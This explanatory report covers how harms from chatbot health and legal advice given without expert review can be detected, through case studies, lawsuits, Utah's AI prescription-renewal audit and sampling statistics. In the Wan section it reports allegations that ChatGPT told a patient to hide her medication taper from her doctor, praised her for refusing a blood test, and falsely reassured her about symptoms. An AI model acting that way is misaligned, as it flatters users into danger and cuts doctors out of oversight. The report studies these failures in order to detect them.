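# How failures are detected when AI gives advice directly to the public and no expert reviews each answer

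## What is lost when no expert checks each answer

Hundreds of millions of people now ask AI chatbots, computer programs that answer questions in ordinary language, whether a rash looks serious, whether they can take two medicines together or whether a landlord can keep a deposit. A company or public body (the provider) offers the chatbot, and the person decides what to do with its answer. No doctor, pharmacist or lawyer reads the answer first, and usually none reads it afterwards. Some answers are wrong, and some of the wrong ones injure people or cost them money. Detecting these harms is a separate problem from improving the answers. Medicine has dealt with versions of this problem for decades, mostly in finding rare side effects of drugs already on sale.

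Human professionals also give bad advice, but their errors tend to surface because other people come across them. Suppose a family doctor prescribes penicillin to a patient who is allergic to it. The pharmacist may see the allergy on file and call the practice. If the pharmacist misses it, the patient breaks out in hives and returns to the practice, where the doctor finds the signed and dated prescription in the patient's record. If the doctor is a trainee, a supervisor may also review the prescription. A patient who is dissatisfied with the practice's response can complain to the board that licenses doctors, which can check other records for the same mistake. Law works in much the same way, except that a solicitor's letter is also read by an opposing solicitor, who has good reason to look for flaws in it.

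Very few of these checks remain when someone asks a chatbot at home. No colleague or pharmacist reviews the answer before the person acts on it. The provider may keep the conversation, but it seldom shows what the person did next or how things turned out, and whoever treats them later has no copy. *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation* (Flashman, 2026) describes British patients who once searched Google and now ask chatbots about their symptoms. Some also ask for a critique of a clinician's treatment or medication plan, so the last opinion they get on advice that went through the ordinary checks sometimes comes from a chatbot.

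Without an expert, users must judge the answers themselves, and the little evidence available suggests that they seldom do so within the conversation. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* examined a year of ChatGPT conversations shared by an opt-in panel of 73,852 people in the United States. Users asked for evidence in 0.22% of conversations about politics and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. The study measured this only for politics. People may well check medical answers more carefully, and the transcripts would not include checks made elsewhere, such as a call to a pharmacist.

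An informal check, such as a quick word with someone qualified, is also hard to get outside clinic hours or far from a hospital. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT in the US happen outside clinic hours, which it defines as 8am to 5pm. That is only somewhat higher than the 60% or so expected if conversations were spread evenly round the clock. OpenAI also counted more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over half an hour's drive from a general hospital.

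One of OpenAI's success stories shows which errors clinicians would still catch. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, typed in the symptoms of her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision. The family had blamed fatigue. The answer raised the possibility of a hypertensive crisis (dangerously high blood pressure) and a stroke, and her mother went into hospital. Clinicians check an answer like that within hours, because it sends the patient to them. If the answer had agreed that she was tired, no clinician would have had a reason to look at her or at the answer. Clinicians therefore tend to catch needless alarm, after a wasted trip, but not false reassurance.

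### How many people ask, and what they are using

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that practical advice has become the largest category of ChatGPT requests, at 28.1%. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people asked about health each day, and that one in four of its 800 million regular users did so each week. By July the weekly number had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The latest daily figure is the one from January. If daily use has grown at the same rate as weekly use, it would now be about 60 million, but that is an extrapolation.

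Legal and official matters come up less often. In the Rutgers University panel, 7.8% of conversations touched on politics, government or law. Just over half of those, or about 4% of all conversations, concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation.

These numbers matter because a harm rate can't be calculated without a denominator, the number of people or conversations exposed to the advice. Fifty injuries among 10,000 users would be a scandal, but fifty among 300 million might be fewer than leaflets would have caused among the same people. The denominator is uncertain, however. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* cites a 2025 study in which OpenAI's researchers said they counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie, so one person with a phone and a laptop can be counted twice. It is also unclear what counts as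 a health question. OpenAI found that over 5% of messages worldwide were about healthcare. The Rutgers team found that 10.2% of its panel's conversations were mainly about health, or 22% when a classifier was applied to every conversation and emotional support was included. All three figures may be right, since their units and populations differ, but a harm rate would change fourfold depending on which was used to calculate the denominator.

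The products also differ, which affects what anyone can find out about them. Most people use general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, which discuss health along with any other subject. EMARKETER's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI, a nonprofit that researches patient safety, ranked the misuse of such chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. ECRI objected partly because their makers did not design them for healthcare and regulators do not oversee them as healthcare products.

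A dedicated health product should be easier to monitor because its scope is clear, but only if people use it for their health questions. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) announced such a product in January 2026, as a separate space where users could connect medical records and health apps. Outside researchers have since tested it with scripted questions. But OpenAI found that among people with access, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside that space, so anyone who checked only the health product before July would have missed most of the health advice its users were getting. In July, the company let ChatGPT draw on the connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

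Some services also act on their own advice. In Utah, for instance, an AI system renews prescriptions. The user has less chance to ignore a mistake because the system has already acted. But an action leaves a record, and a pharmacist handles the prescription before the patient takes the drug, so some of the earlier checks remain.

### Failures, harms and the ones nobody complains about

Here, a *failure* is advice that a competent expert would judge unsafe or wrong for that person. A *harm* is an injury or loss to the user that the advice helped cause. Many failures do no harm because the user ignores the answer or gets lucky. Advice that any expert would have given can also lead to harm, such as when a suitable medicine causes a rare reaction.

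Whether an answer is right depends on the person asking. An ibuprofen dose that suits most adults can be dangerous for someone with failing kidneys who did not think to mention them. Medical records help, but OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the connected medication list after the user has stopped taking it. A reviewer who sees only the record and the answer would approve advice that fits the record but is wrong for the patient.

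Preventing failures is different from detecting them, though companies tend to describe the two together. Most of what OpenAI does with doctors is prevention. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, one "every few minutes", and whose judgements help the company test and improve its models. One review every three minutes would be about 3,400 a week, while ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week. Because of that gap, and because the physicians review example responses, their work cannot check what particular users were told.

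The answers may still be good. In the same work, physicians comparing written answers found fewer faults in those from a recent ChatGPT model than in those from other physicians, who had unlimited time and the internet. The missing check still seems to matter, even if the doctor who would have done it makes more mistakes, because a chatbot's blind spot can affect everyone who asks a similar question, not just one doctor's patients, until somebody finds it. Detecting these failures is also unusually worthwhile, because a single correction can reach everyone who asks.

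Complaints alone will not reveal these failures. In an invented but ordinary case, a man of 52 notices blood when he goes to the toilet, asks a chatbot about it, and is told that haemorrhoids are the most likely explanation. This is true but incomplete. He is reassured, would rate the answer highly, and does not see a doctor. Nine months later he is diagnosed with bowel cancer at a stage where treatment is harder. He may not remember the conversation, or he may remember it and blame himself for waiting. Nobody can say for certain that he would have gone to the doctor without it.

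*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults. Nearly all who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, and some use it to reach a diagnosis on their own. They may be right, but one would expect people who were falsely reassured to find the answers helpful too, so user satisfaction cannot show who was well advised.

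Similar cases occur outside medicine. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she does not qualify for a benefit, she never applies. The benefits office never refuses her, so she has no decision to appeal and no reason to suspect that she has lost anything.

### From a harm to a counted case

A harm is counted only if someone notices it, connects it to the advice and reports it, and the report reaches a person or body that keeps count. The harm to the man with bowel cancer is noticed but not connected to the advice, and the harm to the woman without her benefit is not noticed at all.

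Connecting harm to AI advice depends on somebody mentioning the advice. A doctor will ask which medicines a patient takes, but may not think to ask where the patient got the idea of stopping one, and the patient may be too embarrassed to say. Anyone who does make the connection then has to know where to report it. Reiter points out in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that the UK and many other countries require reports of harmful incidents with medicines and medical devices, but he found no comparable duty for chatbots. A few websites collect accounts from the public, but most people have never heard of them. Feedback that users give inside the chatbot goes to the company, which treats it as commercially sensitive, so even a written report may not reach anyone outside the company who counts these harms.

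Invented numbers can illustrate how quickly cases are lost. Suppose a chatbot's advice contributes to 1,000 harms in a year, and clinicians see half of the people affected, or 500. The clinician or the patient links the harm to the chatbot in a tenth of those cases, or 50, and somebody reports a tenth of those, or 5. If one report goes to the provider, one to a newspaper and the other three to three different websites, each recipient has only one isolated report.

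Estimating the true number of harms from the 5 reports requires knowing the fraction of cases lost at each step, and nobody knows it. If clinicians had made the link in half the cases instead of a tenth, the same 5 reports would have meant 200 harms, not 1,000. Reports can also double in a month with no change in harm if press coverage prompts doctors to ask about chatbots. The 5 reported cases are also unlikely to be typical, because sudden and strange injuries are more likely to be reported than late diagnoses.

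### Ways of looking, and how to judge them

There are five main ways of finding failures without waiting for the whole chain to work, or of strengthening it:

- In a *sampled audit*, experts go back over a chosen fraction of real conversations or decisions and judge each one.
- In a *scripted test*, testers write the questions, put them to the system and grade the answers, with no real user involved.
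- *Outcome follow-up* means finding out what happened to users after the advice, by asking them or from records.
- An *adverse event report* is an account of a suspected harm that a user, relative or professional sends in.
- *Conversation monitoring* is automated scanning of all or most conversations for signs of danger or bad advice.

Audits, tests and monitoring are ways to find failures, including those the user never noticed, while follow-up and reports are ways to find harms. Several similar reports may form a *signal*, a pattern that suggests a new risk and warrants investigation but does not prove a cause. Unlike scripted tests, audits and monitoring intrude on privacy, because a person or a program has to read what users wrote in private.

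Two numbers describe how well any such method sorts good advice from bad. *Sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it flags. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. When failures are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. If 1,000 of a million conversations were failures, a monitor with a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1% (invented figures again) would flag 900 real failures and 9,990 harmless conversations. An expert who reviewed the flags would find a real failure in only about one of every twelve.

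This is also why published improvements can be hard to interpret. OpenAI reports that its automated monitors flagged possible factual problems in 71% fewer health responses than two months before, but it did not give the rate itself. A fall from 1% to 0.29% would still leave 2.9 million flagged responses in every billion, while a fall from 0.01% would leave 29,000. Readers would also need to know the monitors' sensitivity to estimate how many errors went unflagged.

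*Statistical power* is the chance that a study or audit of a given size detects a real effect. If one answer in 1,000 is a failure, an expert who reads 100 random conversations has roughly a 10% chance of finding at least one failure. Reading 3,000 raises that chance to 95%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that failures had doubled, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000, experts would need to read about 23,500 conversations from before the change and as many from after it.

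## Two patients whose injuries were traced to a chatbot

Two well-documented injuries linked to ChatGPT's advice both happened in Seattle. The first came to light because a hospital laboratory returned a strange result. The doctors know what poisoned their patient but have never seen the answer he got from ChatGPT. The second came to light because two parents read the messages on their dead daughter's phone. The whole conversation survives, but it is unclear how far it contributed to her death.

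### The man who replaced his salt

A 60-year-old man went to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and did not mention taking any medicines or supplements. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes how his doctors reached a diagnosis. His blood chloride measured 126 millimoles per litre, well above the normal limit of 108, but the levels of other charged particles in his blood did not fit a true excess of chloride. After talking to poison control specialists, the doctors suspected that the laboratory's test was mistaking another substance for chloride. They ruled out aspirin, which left bromide, a chemical relative of chloride that was once common in over-the-counter remedies for insomnia and anxiety. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per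 litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3.

The man grew more paranoid, began to hallucinate and tried to escape, so the hospital held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic drug. Nobody had mentioned a chatbot yet. After he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and had been surprised to find advice only about cutting down on sodium. He decided to cut out chloride as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

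The doctors found the poisoning, but they learned of the link to ChatGPT from the patient and could have treated him just as well without knowing about it. If he had not mentioned the chatbot, they would have recorded that he poisoned himself with a chemical from the internet.

The authors had no access to the conversation, and they write that they will never know for certain what he read. They asked ChatGPT 3.5, one of two versions he might have used, what chloride can be replaced with. The answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. The model could therefore produce this kind of answer, but he may not have received one, because answers vary between attempts and depend on what the user has already written.

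Whether the chatbot's answer was a failure depends on how he worded his question, which could be established only from the log. The paper suggests that the swap he read about was meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. If he asked a chemistry question without mentioning food, a competent chemist might have given the same answer, and it would be hard to call it a failure. If he said that he wanted to cook with the substance, the answer was dangerous.

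Some of this uncertainty is missing from press accounts. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that the chatbot suggested the swap and that the doctors later asked it about removing chloride from the diet, but the case report makes neither claim. Anyone who collected such cases from the press would therefore record this one as more certain than the doctors described it. OpenAI's response at the time did not address the answer itself. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

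### Bowen Wan

Bowen Wan was a 31-year-old software engineer at Amazon who had lived with epilepsy since her teens. Her story became public in October 2026, when The New York Times published *She trusted ChatGPT with her medication decisions. It cost her everything* (2026) and her parents filed a lawsuit the same day. She had been on medical leave since 2021 and rarely went out because she feared having a seizure in public. By 2025 she was sending ChatGPT more than 1,500 messages a week, in Chinese.

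Lamotrigine had reduced the seizures of a woman with epilepsy to a few a month (Colliander, *Föräldrar stämmer OpenAI*, 2026). In November 2025 she learned that Amazon was cutting her job. She worried that the drug slowed her speech and would spoil her interviews, and in January she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it. Her parents allege that a plan that began on January 16 took her from 400 milligrams a day to zero in about 25 days (EconoTimes, *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug*, 2026).

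The speed of that plan might not have alarmed a reviewer. The drug's US label warns against stopping abruptly and calls for reducing the dose in stages over at least two weeks, so 25 days is within the guidance. The problem was stopping the drug at all, and then carrying on when symptoms appeared. Her epilepsy specialist, Nicholas Poolos, told the newspaper that it would have been malpractice for him to take away a medicine that was clearly working.

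Poolos had a chance to notice the problem months earlier. In 2025 Wan asked to change an antidepressant, and he questioned why she wanted such a low dose. He did not know that ChatGPT had helped her write the request, The New York Times reports. She then asked ChatGPT whether she could cut up the tablets without telling him. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes the reply, which began "yes, you can absolutely do that" and called this a "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tacitly permit. Several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard the term. The reply was already a failure, though it led to no known harm, and it would probably have stayed unknown if she had lived.

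Another chance to detect the problem came on January 29, when a doctor wanted a blood test that would have shown her lamotrigine level. Her parents allege that ChatGPT had advised her not to mention the taper and later praised her for declining the test. A few days later she told her father on the phone that she was splitting her tablets, and he begged her to listen to her doctors. She then went silent for minutes, and he thought she was having a seizure. When she described the call to ChatGPT the next day, it replied that she didn't need to worry so much about her health.

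Wan's specialist, another doctor who offered the right test, and her worried father could each have caught the mistake. If the allegations are true, the advice helped her bypass all three.

She also reported trouble reading and gaps in her awareness, which ChatGPT attributed to her brain adjusting. The newspaper counted at least 158 times she expressed worry about the reduction. In her last message, on February 11, she asked about pain in her head, and ChatGPT answered that it was not dangerous. She died on or about February 12, and her body lay in the apartment until February 14. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, which gave no reason to suspect a chatbot. Her parents made the connection when they looked through her phone while settling her affairs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *27万条消息与最后的断药计划* (2026).

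OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. He added that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations and asking for missing background, and that ChatGPT does not replace medical care. These points may be true, but they do not bear on whether the older model's answers contributed to her death. No court has yet ruled on the parents' claims.

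### How to judge cause in a single case

People who assess suspected side effects of drugs usually look at the timing, other possible explanations and whether the harm stops when the exposure stops. They also need evidence that the patient took the drug. For a chatbot, the equivalent evidence is the conversation log. Chatbot cases are more complicated because assessors must show both that the answer led the person to act and that the action caused the injury.

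In both cases, the timing is consistent with the chatbot's advice having caused the injury. The man developed symptoms during three months of eating bromide, although the date of his conversation with ChatGPT comes from his own account. Wan's dates are exact. Her symptoms began within days of the first reduction, the plan would have reached zero around February 10, and she died about two days later.

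When so many people use a product, harm that occurs soon after use is weak evidence by itself that the product caused it. Each week, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health. If one in 500 of them died in a year, a lower death rate than in almost any country, about 11,500 would die in any given week, all within days of a health conversation. Some would have asked about the illness that killed them, but most of those deaths would have nothing to do with the answers.

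The man's bromide level was some 230 times the upper limit, which makes other explanations for his psychosis hard to believe. He had an extremely restrictive diet and was short of several vitamins, including B12. A lack of B12 can itself cause psychosis, but with so much bromide in his blood it would explain little of his illness. The link to ChatGPT is less certain. He had studied nutrition at college and had a theory of his own, so he might have found sodium bromide through a search engine.

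The cause of death is harder to establish in Wan's case. People with severe epilepsy can die suddenly even if they take every tablet, and her seizures had been bad enough for doctors to discuss brain surgery. After her death, her lamotrigine level was 0.64 micrograms per millilitre, about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's range. This confirms that she had very little of the drug in her body. Uncontrolled seizures raise the risk of sudden death, so the low level makes it more likely that the lack of medication killed her, but doesn't prove it.

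She might also have cut the dose without any encouragement, since she had changed her medication on her own before, as her father knew. But the 158 worries are evidence against this, because someone who hesitates that often might well have stopped cutting it if ChatGPT had consistently told her to.

The next test, which drug assessors call *dechallenge*, is whether the patient recovers once the exposure stops. The man's case met it almost perfectly. He ate no more bromide in hospital, and over three weeks his blood returned to normal and his psychosis faded. The antipsychotic drug could explain part of that, but he was still well two weeks after leaving hospital, when he was no longer taking it. His recovery suggests that bromide had made him ill, but it doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote.

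No such test is possible for Wan. She came close to trying it in her final days, when she asked ChatGPT whether she should restart lamotrigine and taper more slowly. It told her to stay at zero. If she had restarted the drug and the gaps in her awareness had stopped, she and her doctors would have learned what was causing them.

The chat log is missing in the man's case but complete in hers, with more than 270,000 messages over three years. Over several hours in January, ChatGPT went from suggesting that she consult a doctor to praising her for managing the medication herself. A reviewer who saw only the first answers might have judged them acceptable.

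On this evidence, bromide almost certainly caused the man's illness, and ChatGPT probably contributed to his taking it. Wan's log is strong evidence that ChatGPT encouraged her to stop her medicine. Stopping it probably killed her, but this is unproven.

### What lawsuits add

The Wan family did not need a court to get the log, because it was on their daughter's phone. Once a lawsuit goes ahead, however, plaintiffs can also demand the company's internal records and question its employees under oath. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company's automated systems had marked 377 messages as self-harm content, which outsiders could not have guessed from the conversation. Since the systems had in some sense detected the danger, the question becomes what anyone did about it.

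A complaint is one side's account, not sworn evidence of this kind, and lawyers with 270,000 messages to choose from will quote the worst. The company can quote others in reply, but many lawsuits settle before a judge or jury has weighed either selection. A complaint can still point to things worth checking. Colliander reports that Wan's parents contrast OpenAI's fixed rule against its models reproducing copyrighted text with its limit on medical advice, which they argue is only a default that a user can talk the model out of. If they are right, that would help explain why the early warnings faded.

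Lawsuits are also slow. Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died on May 31, 2025. His parents' complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT recommended the drug combination that killed him, is dated May 12, 2026 (PPC Land, 2026). Wan's parents sued in October, eight and a half months after her death. The model she had used, GPT-4o, was removed from ChatGPT on February 13, the day after she probably died, so by the time they sued, nobody could put her questions to it there. This will be a common difficulty, because companies replace models faster than families can bring cases. The company can then truthfully reply that the version in question is gone, and the lawsuit can't show whether its successor makes the same mistake.

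The cases that reach court are not a representative sample, because someone has to suffer a serious injury, find the conversation and persuade a lawyer to take the case. Jay Edelson, who represents Raine's parents, says that cases in such unsettled areas of law are inherently riskier and hard to value. A firm facing that risk has good reason to prefer a case with a death and a shocking transcript to one in which wrong advice made someone lose a few months of benefits.

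False reassurance can get through this filter if the result is dramatic enough. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that came before a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*). OpenAI says the chatbot is not intended to replace medical professionals. An embolism becomes apparent within days or weeks, but it would be much harder to sue over a cancer that grew for a year after a reassuring answer.

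Cause is harder to establish in David Rosenthal's suit. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports that Rosenthal, 39, was hospitalized with mental health problems soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He alleges that it helped him choose medications, gave him dosing instructions and reassured him when he went against his doctor. The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having caused harm, but people who ask about psychiatric drugs are often already unwell. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), who describe a patient with psychosis linked to chatbot use, note that it remains unclear to what extent such cases are new illnesses or existing ones getting worse.

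The Wan suit is now before the same San Francisco judge as other Californian cases against OpenAI. Grouping the cases may make their similarities easier to see, as collecting harm reports does, but the group includes only cases that a lawyer chose to bring.

### From one case to a rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure happens. If Wan's log is authentic, GPT-4o could help a patient stop a drug she needed and hide this from her doctors. Advice to keep something from a doctor is also specific enough for testers to try to reproduce or for automated scans to look for.

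Wan's log doesn't show how often such injuries happen, because it would read the same whether hers was the only case of its kind or there were thousands more that never came to light. Estimating a rate requires starting with the advice instead of the injuries, and counting the sound answers along with the bad ones.

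## Reviewing a sample of decisions: Utah's AI prescription renewals

In Utah, doctors have been reviewing an AI system's decisions about prescription renewals, whether or not anyone complained. The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a health chatbot and video visits with doctors, and it renews only prescriptions that a clinician has already written. State law reserves this task for licensed professionals, but Utah can suspend such rules for companies that test AI products under its supervision. In return, Doctronic agreed to a three-phase medical review. The Salt Lake Tribune (2026) reports that the 12-month agreement began in October 2025 and that the first renewals went out in December. The public launch was in January 2026.

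Renewals are much easier to audit than conversations with a general chatbot because each decision is either to renew or to refer the patient to a doctor, and the company knows how many requests it received. Utah's renewals are therefore close to a best case for sampled audits.

### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title, sets out the terms. The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if the drug is on a list of about 190, which includes blood pressure pills, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

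Patients first prove who they are and photograph the pill bottle or its label. They then answer questions about why they take the drug, whether it still works, and any side effects, allergies, other medicines or recent changes in their health. Doctronic also checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of dispensed drugs. The request goes to a doctor licensed in Utah if the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, answers conflict, the case falls outside the guidelines, or something suggests a complication. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. An Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription in Salt Lake City, but the site rejected the request and offered a video visit (*Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*, 2026).

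In phase one, which covers the first 250 patients, a doctor reads every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, doctors read every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the renewal has gone out. In phase three, they read 5–10% of renewals each month. The company also analyses the referred cases every quarter, and a language model checks every conversation.

The agreement requires review of "the first 250 patients processed through the system", which means 250 across all drugs. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also gives the figure as 250 patients. However, Fortune (2026) reports 250 renewals for each category of medication, and Axios, citing Politico, reports 250 for each drug class. The agreement sorts its drugs into at least nine classes, so 250 for each would mean at least 2,250 reviews instead of 250.

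However, the 250 is a minimum. The state has said Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase, and in July doctors were still reading every renewal.

### What the reviewers found

In May 2026, Utah published results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as recent laboratory results. They considered 69% of the referrals appropriate and the rest overly cautious.

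The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. When a reviewer wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case and usually thought the information unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate.

Later figures come from reports that Doctronic sent to the state. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained them, and the public radio station KUER published them on October 22. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), people made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them, about a quarter. That share is hard to reconcile with a system that recommends renewal in 72% of cases. The most likely explanation is that the two percentages have different denominators. A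 request can end before the system reaches a decision, for instance because the drug is not on the list or the photograph is unreadable, and the May figures may have left such requests out.

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events. If the 97% was calculated the same way as in May, it is the share of renewals that at least one of two doctors approved, and agreement with a single doctor was 91%. The state has since started its own review, using ten volunteer clinicians. In 13 of the renewals reviewed, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI on safety grounds. That would be about 2% if they had read 600 renewals, and more if they had read fewer.

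This does not mean that 13 patients were harmed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that, about three months after the launch, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements up to then and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". But the company was assessing its own system, and a patient whose drug gradually becomes unsuitable may not show symptoms within three months.

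### The licensing board's objections

The agreement promised to share the pilot's results with the state's medical licensing board, but the board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On April 20, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for its immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision about the dose, side effects and new interactions, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

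The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch, that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that the state could cancel the agreement at any time. The department invited the board to look at the data, particularly how often the AI and the doctors agreed, and complained that the members had written their letter outside a public meeting. The Utah Medical Licensing Board later voted unanimously at a meeting to ratify the letter.

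The state's reply is convincing for phase one, because a doctor who must sign every prescription can stop a bad one. It is much less convincing for phase three, when most renewals will go out without a doctor reading them first. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, argued that agreement rates alone do not show that the system is safe to work by itself, and that an evaluation should also measure whether the system misses clinically important problems.

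In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, the family doctor who chairs the board, gave the example of blood thinners, which are on the list but become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said that when he sees patients after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

Objections like this have already led to proposed changes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. For blood thinners, it proposed questions about bleeding before each refill and a required doctor's visit after about 90 days. It was a response to public comments by members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards, who could see the problem from the list of drugs without reading any conversations. The audit might have taken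 years to find it, because fewer than 600 renewals spread over about 190 drugs is about three per drug, and the reviewers may have seen few flecainide patients, or none.

### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose that doctors review the first 250 patients and find nothing wrong. The failure rate could still be well above zero.

If the true share of failures is *p*, the chance that one randomly chosen case is sound is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* such cases are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls as *p* rises, and statisticians usually set the upper limit for *p* at the value where it reaches 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so the limit is roughly 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. After *n* cases without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence.

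The upper limit on the failure rate is 1.2% after 250 clean cases and 0.3% after 1,000. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean reviews. If ChatGPT gave dangerous answers at that rate to the 300 million people who ask it about health each week, 3,000 people a week would get one.

The rule also applies to Doctronic's claim of no adverse events. With fewer than 600 completed renewals, the true rate could still be one in 200, even if the company had heard about every patient who was harmed. The agreement requires Doctronic to report only the harms it learns of.

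These limits depend on the reviewers recognising every failure they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles, to 2.4% after 250 cases. The limits also depend on later patients resembling the first ones, but people who try an AI refill service in its first weeks may be younger or healthier than those who come later.

The results of earlier reviews also apply only while the system stays the same. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests, now that doctors have judged many of its referrals overly cautious. The state says it is in no rush for that change. The earlier reviews would not cover the additional approvals, which are the borderline cases where mistakes are most likely.

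A single limit for all drugs can also hide a problem with one of them. If 25 of the first 250 patients take blood thinners and all 25 renewals are sound, the failure rate for blood thinners could still be as high as about 11%. So it matters whether Doctronic counts 250 patients overall or 250 per class. With 250 in each class, the 1.2% limit would apply to blood thinners separately.

The sampling rate in phase three is 5–10% of renewals a month, but how much the reviews can show depends on the number reviewed. At the pace of January to September, the AI would complete fewer than 70 renewals a month, and doctors would read between three and seven of them. If they found no failures in a year, the true failure rate could still be around 4% if they read a tenth of renewals, or 7% if they read a twentieth. If the service grew to 100,000 renewals a month, reading 5% would mean 5,000 reviews, and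 after one month with no failures found, the true rate could still be up to 0.06%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has also raised the idea of clinicians reviewing samples of AI output, and any such rule would need to set a number of reviews as well as a percentage.

Sampling also does little to protect individual patients. In phase three, doctors read no more than 10% of renewals, so at least 90% of the bad ones go unread. If a fault affected ten patients in a month, doctors would have a 65% chance of reading at least one of those cases with a 10% sample, and a 40% chance with a 5% sample.

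### Random and risk-weighted samples

Reviewers can find more failures by looking where failures are likely. In an example with invented numbers, 100 of a chatbot's million conversations contain dangerous advice. A screening program flags 20,000 conversations as suspicious, including 80 of the dangerous ones. Reviewers have time to read 1,000 conversations.

| Where the reviewers look | Conversations | Dangerous ones | Expected finds per 1,000 read | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one |
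|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 80 | 4 | about 750 |
| Unflagged | 980,000 | 20 | 0.02 | about 147,000 |
| Random, from all | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 | about 30,000 |

Reading flagged conversations is 40 times as productive as reading random ones, so a team that wants examples of dangerous advice in order to fix the cause should read the flagged ones.

The 20 dangerous conversations that the program missed are hard to find because they are spread among 980,000 unflagged ones, a rate of one in 49,000. Reviewers who read 1,000 unflagged conversations will almost certainly find none of them. By the rule of three, the true rate among unflagged conversations could then be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 2,940 dangerous conversations instead of 20. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the program had caught 80% of the dangerous conversations or less than 3%.

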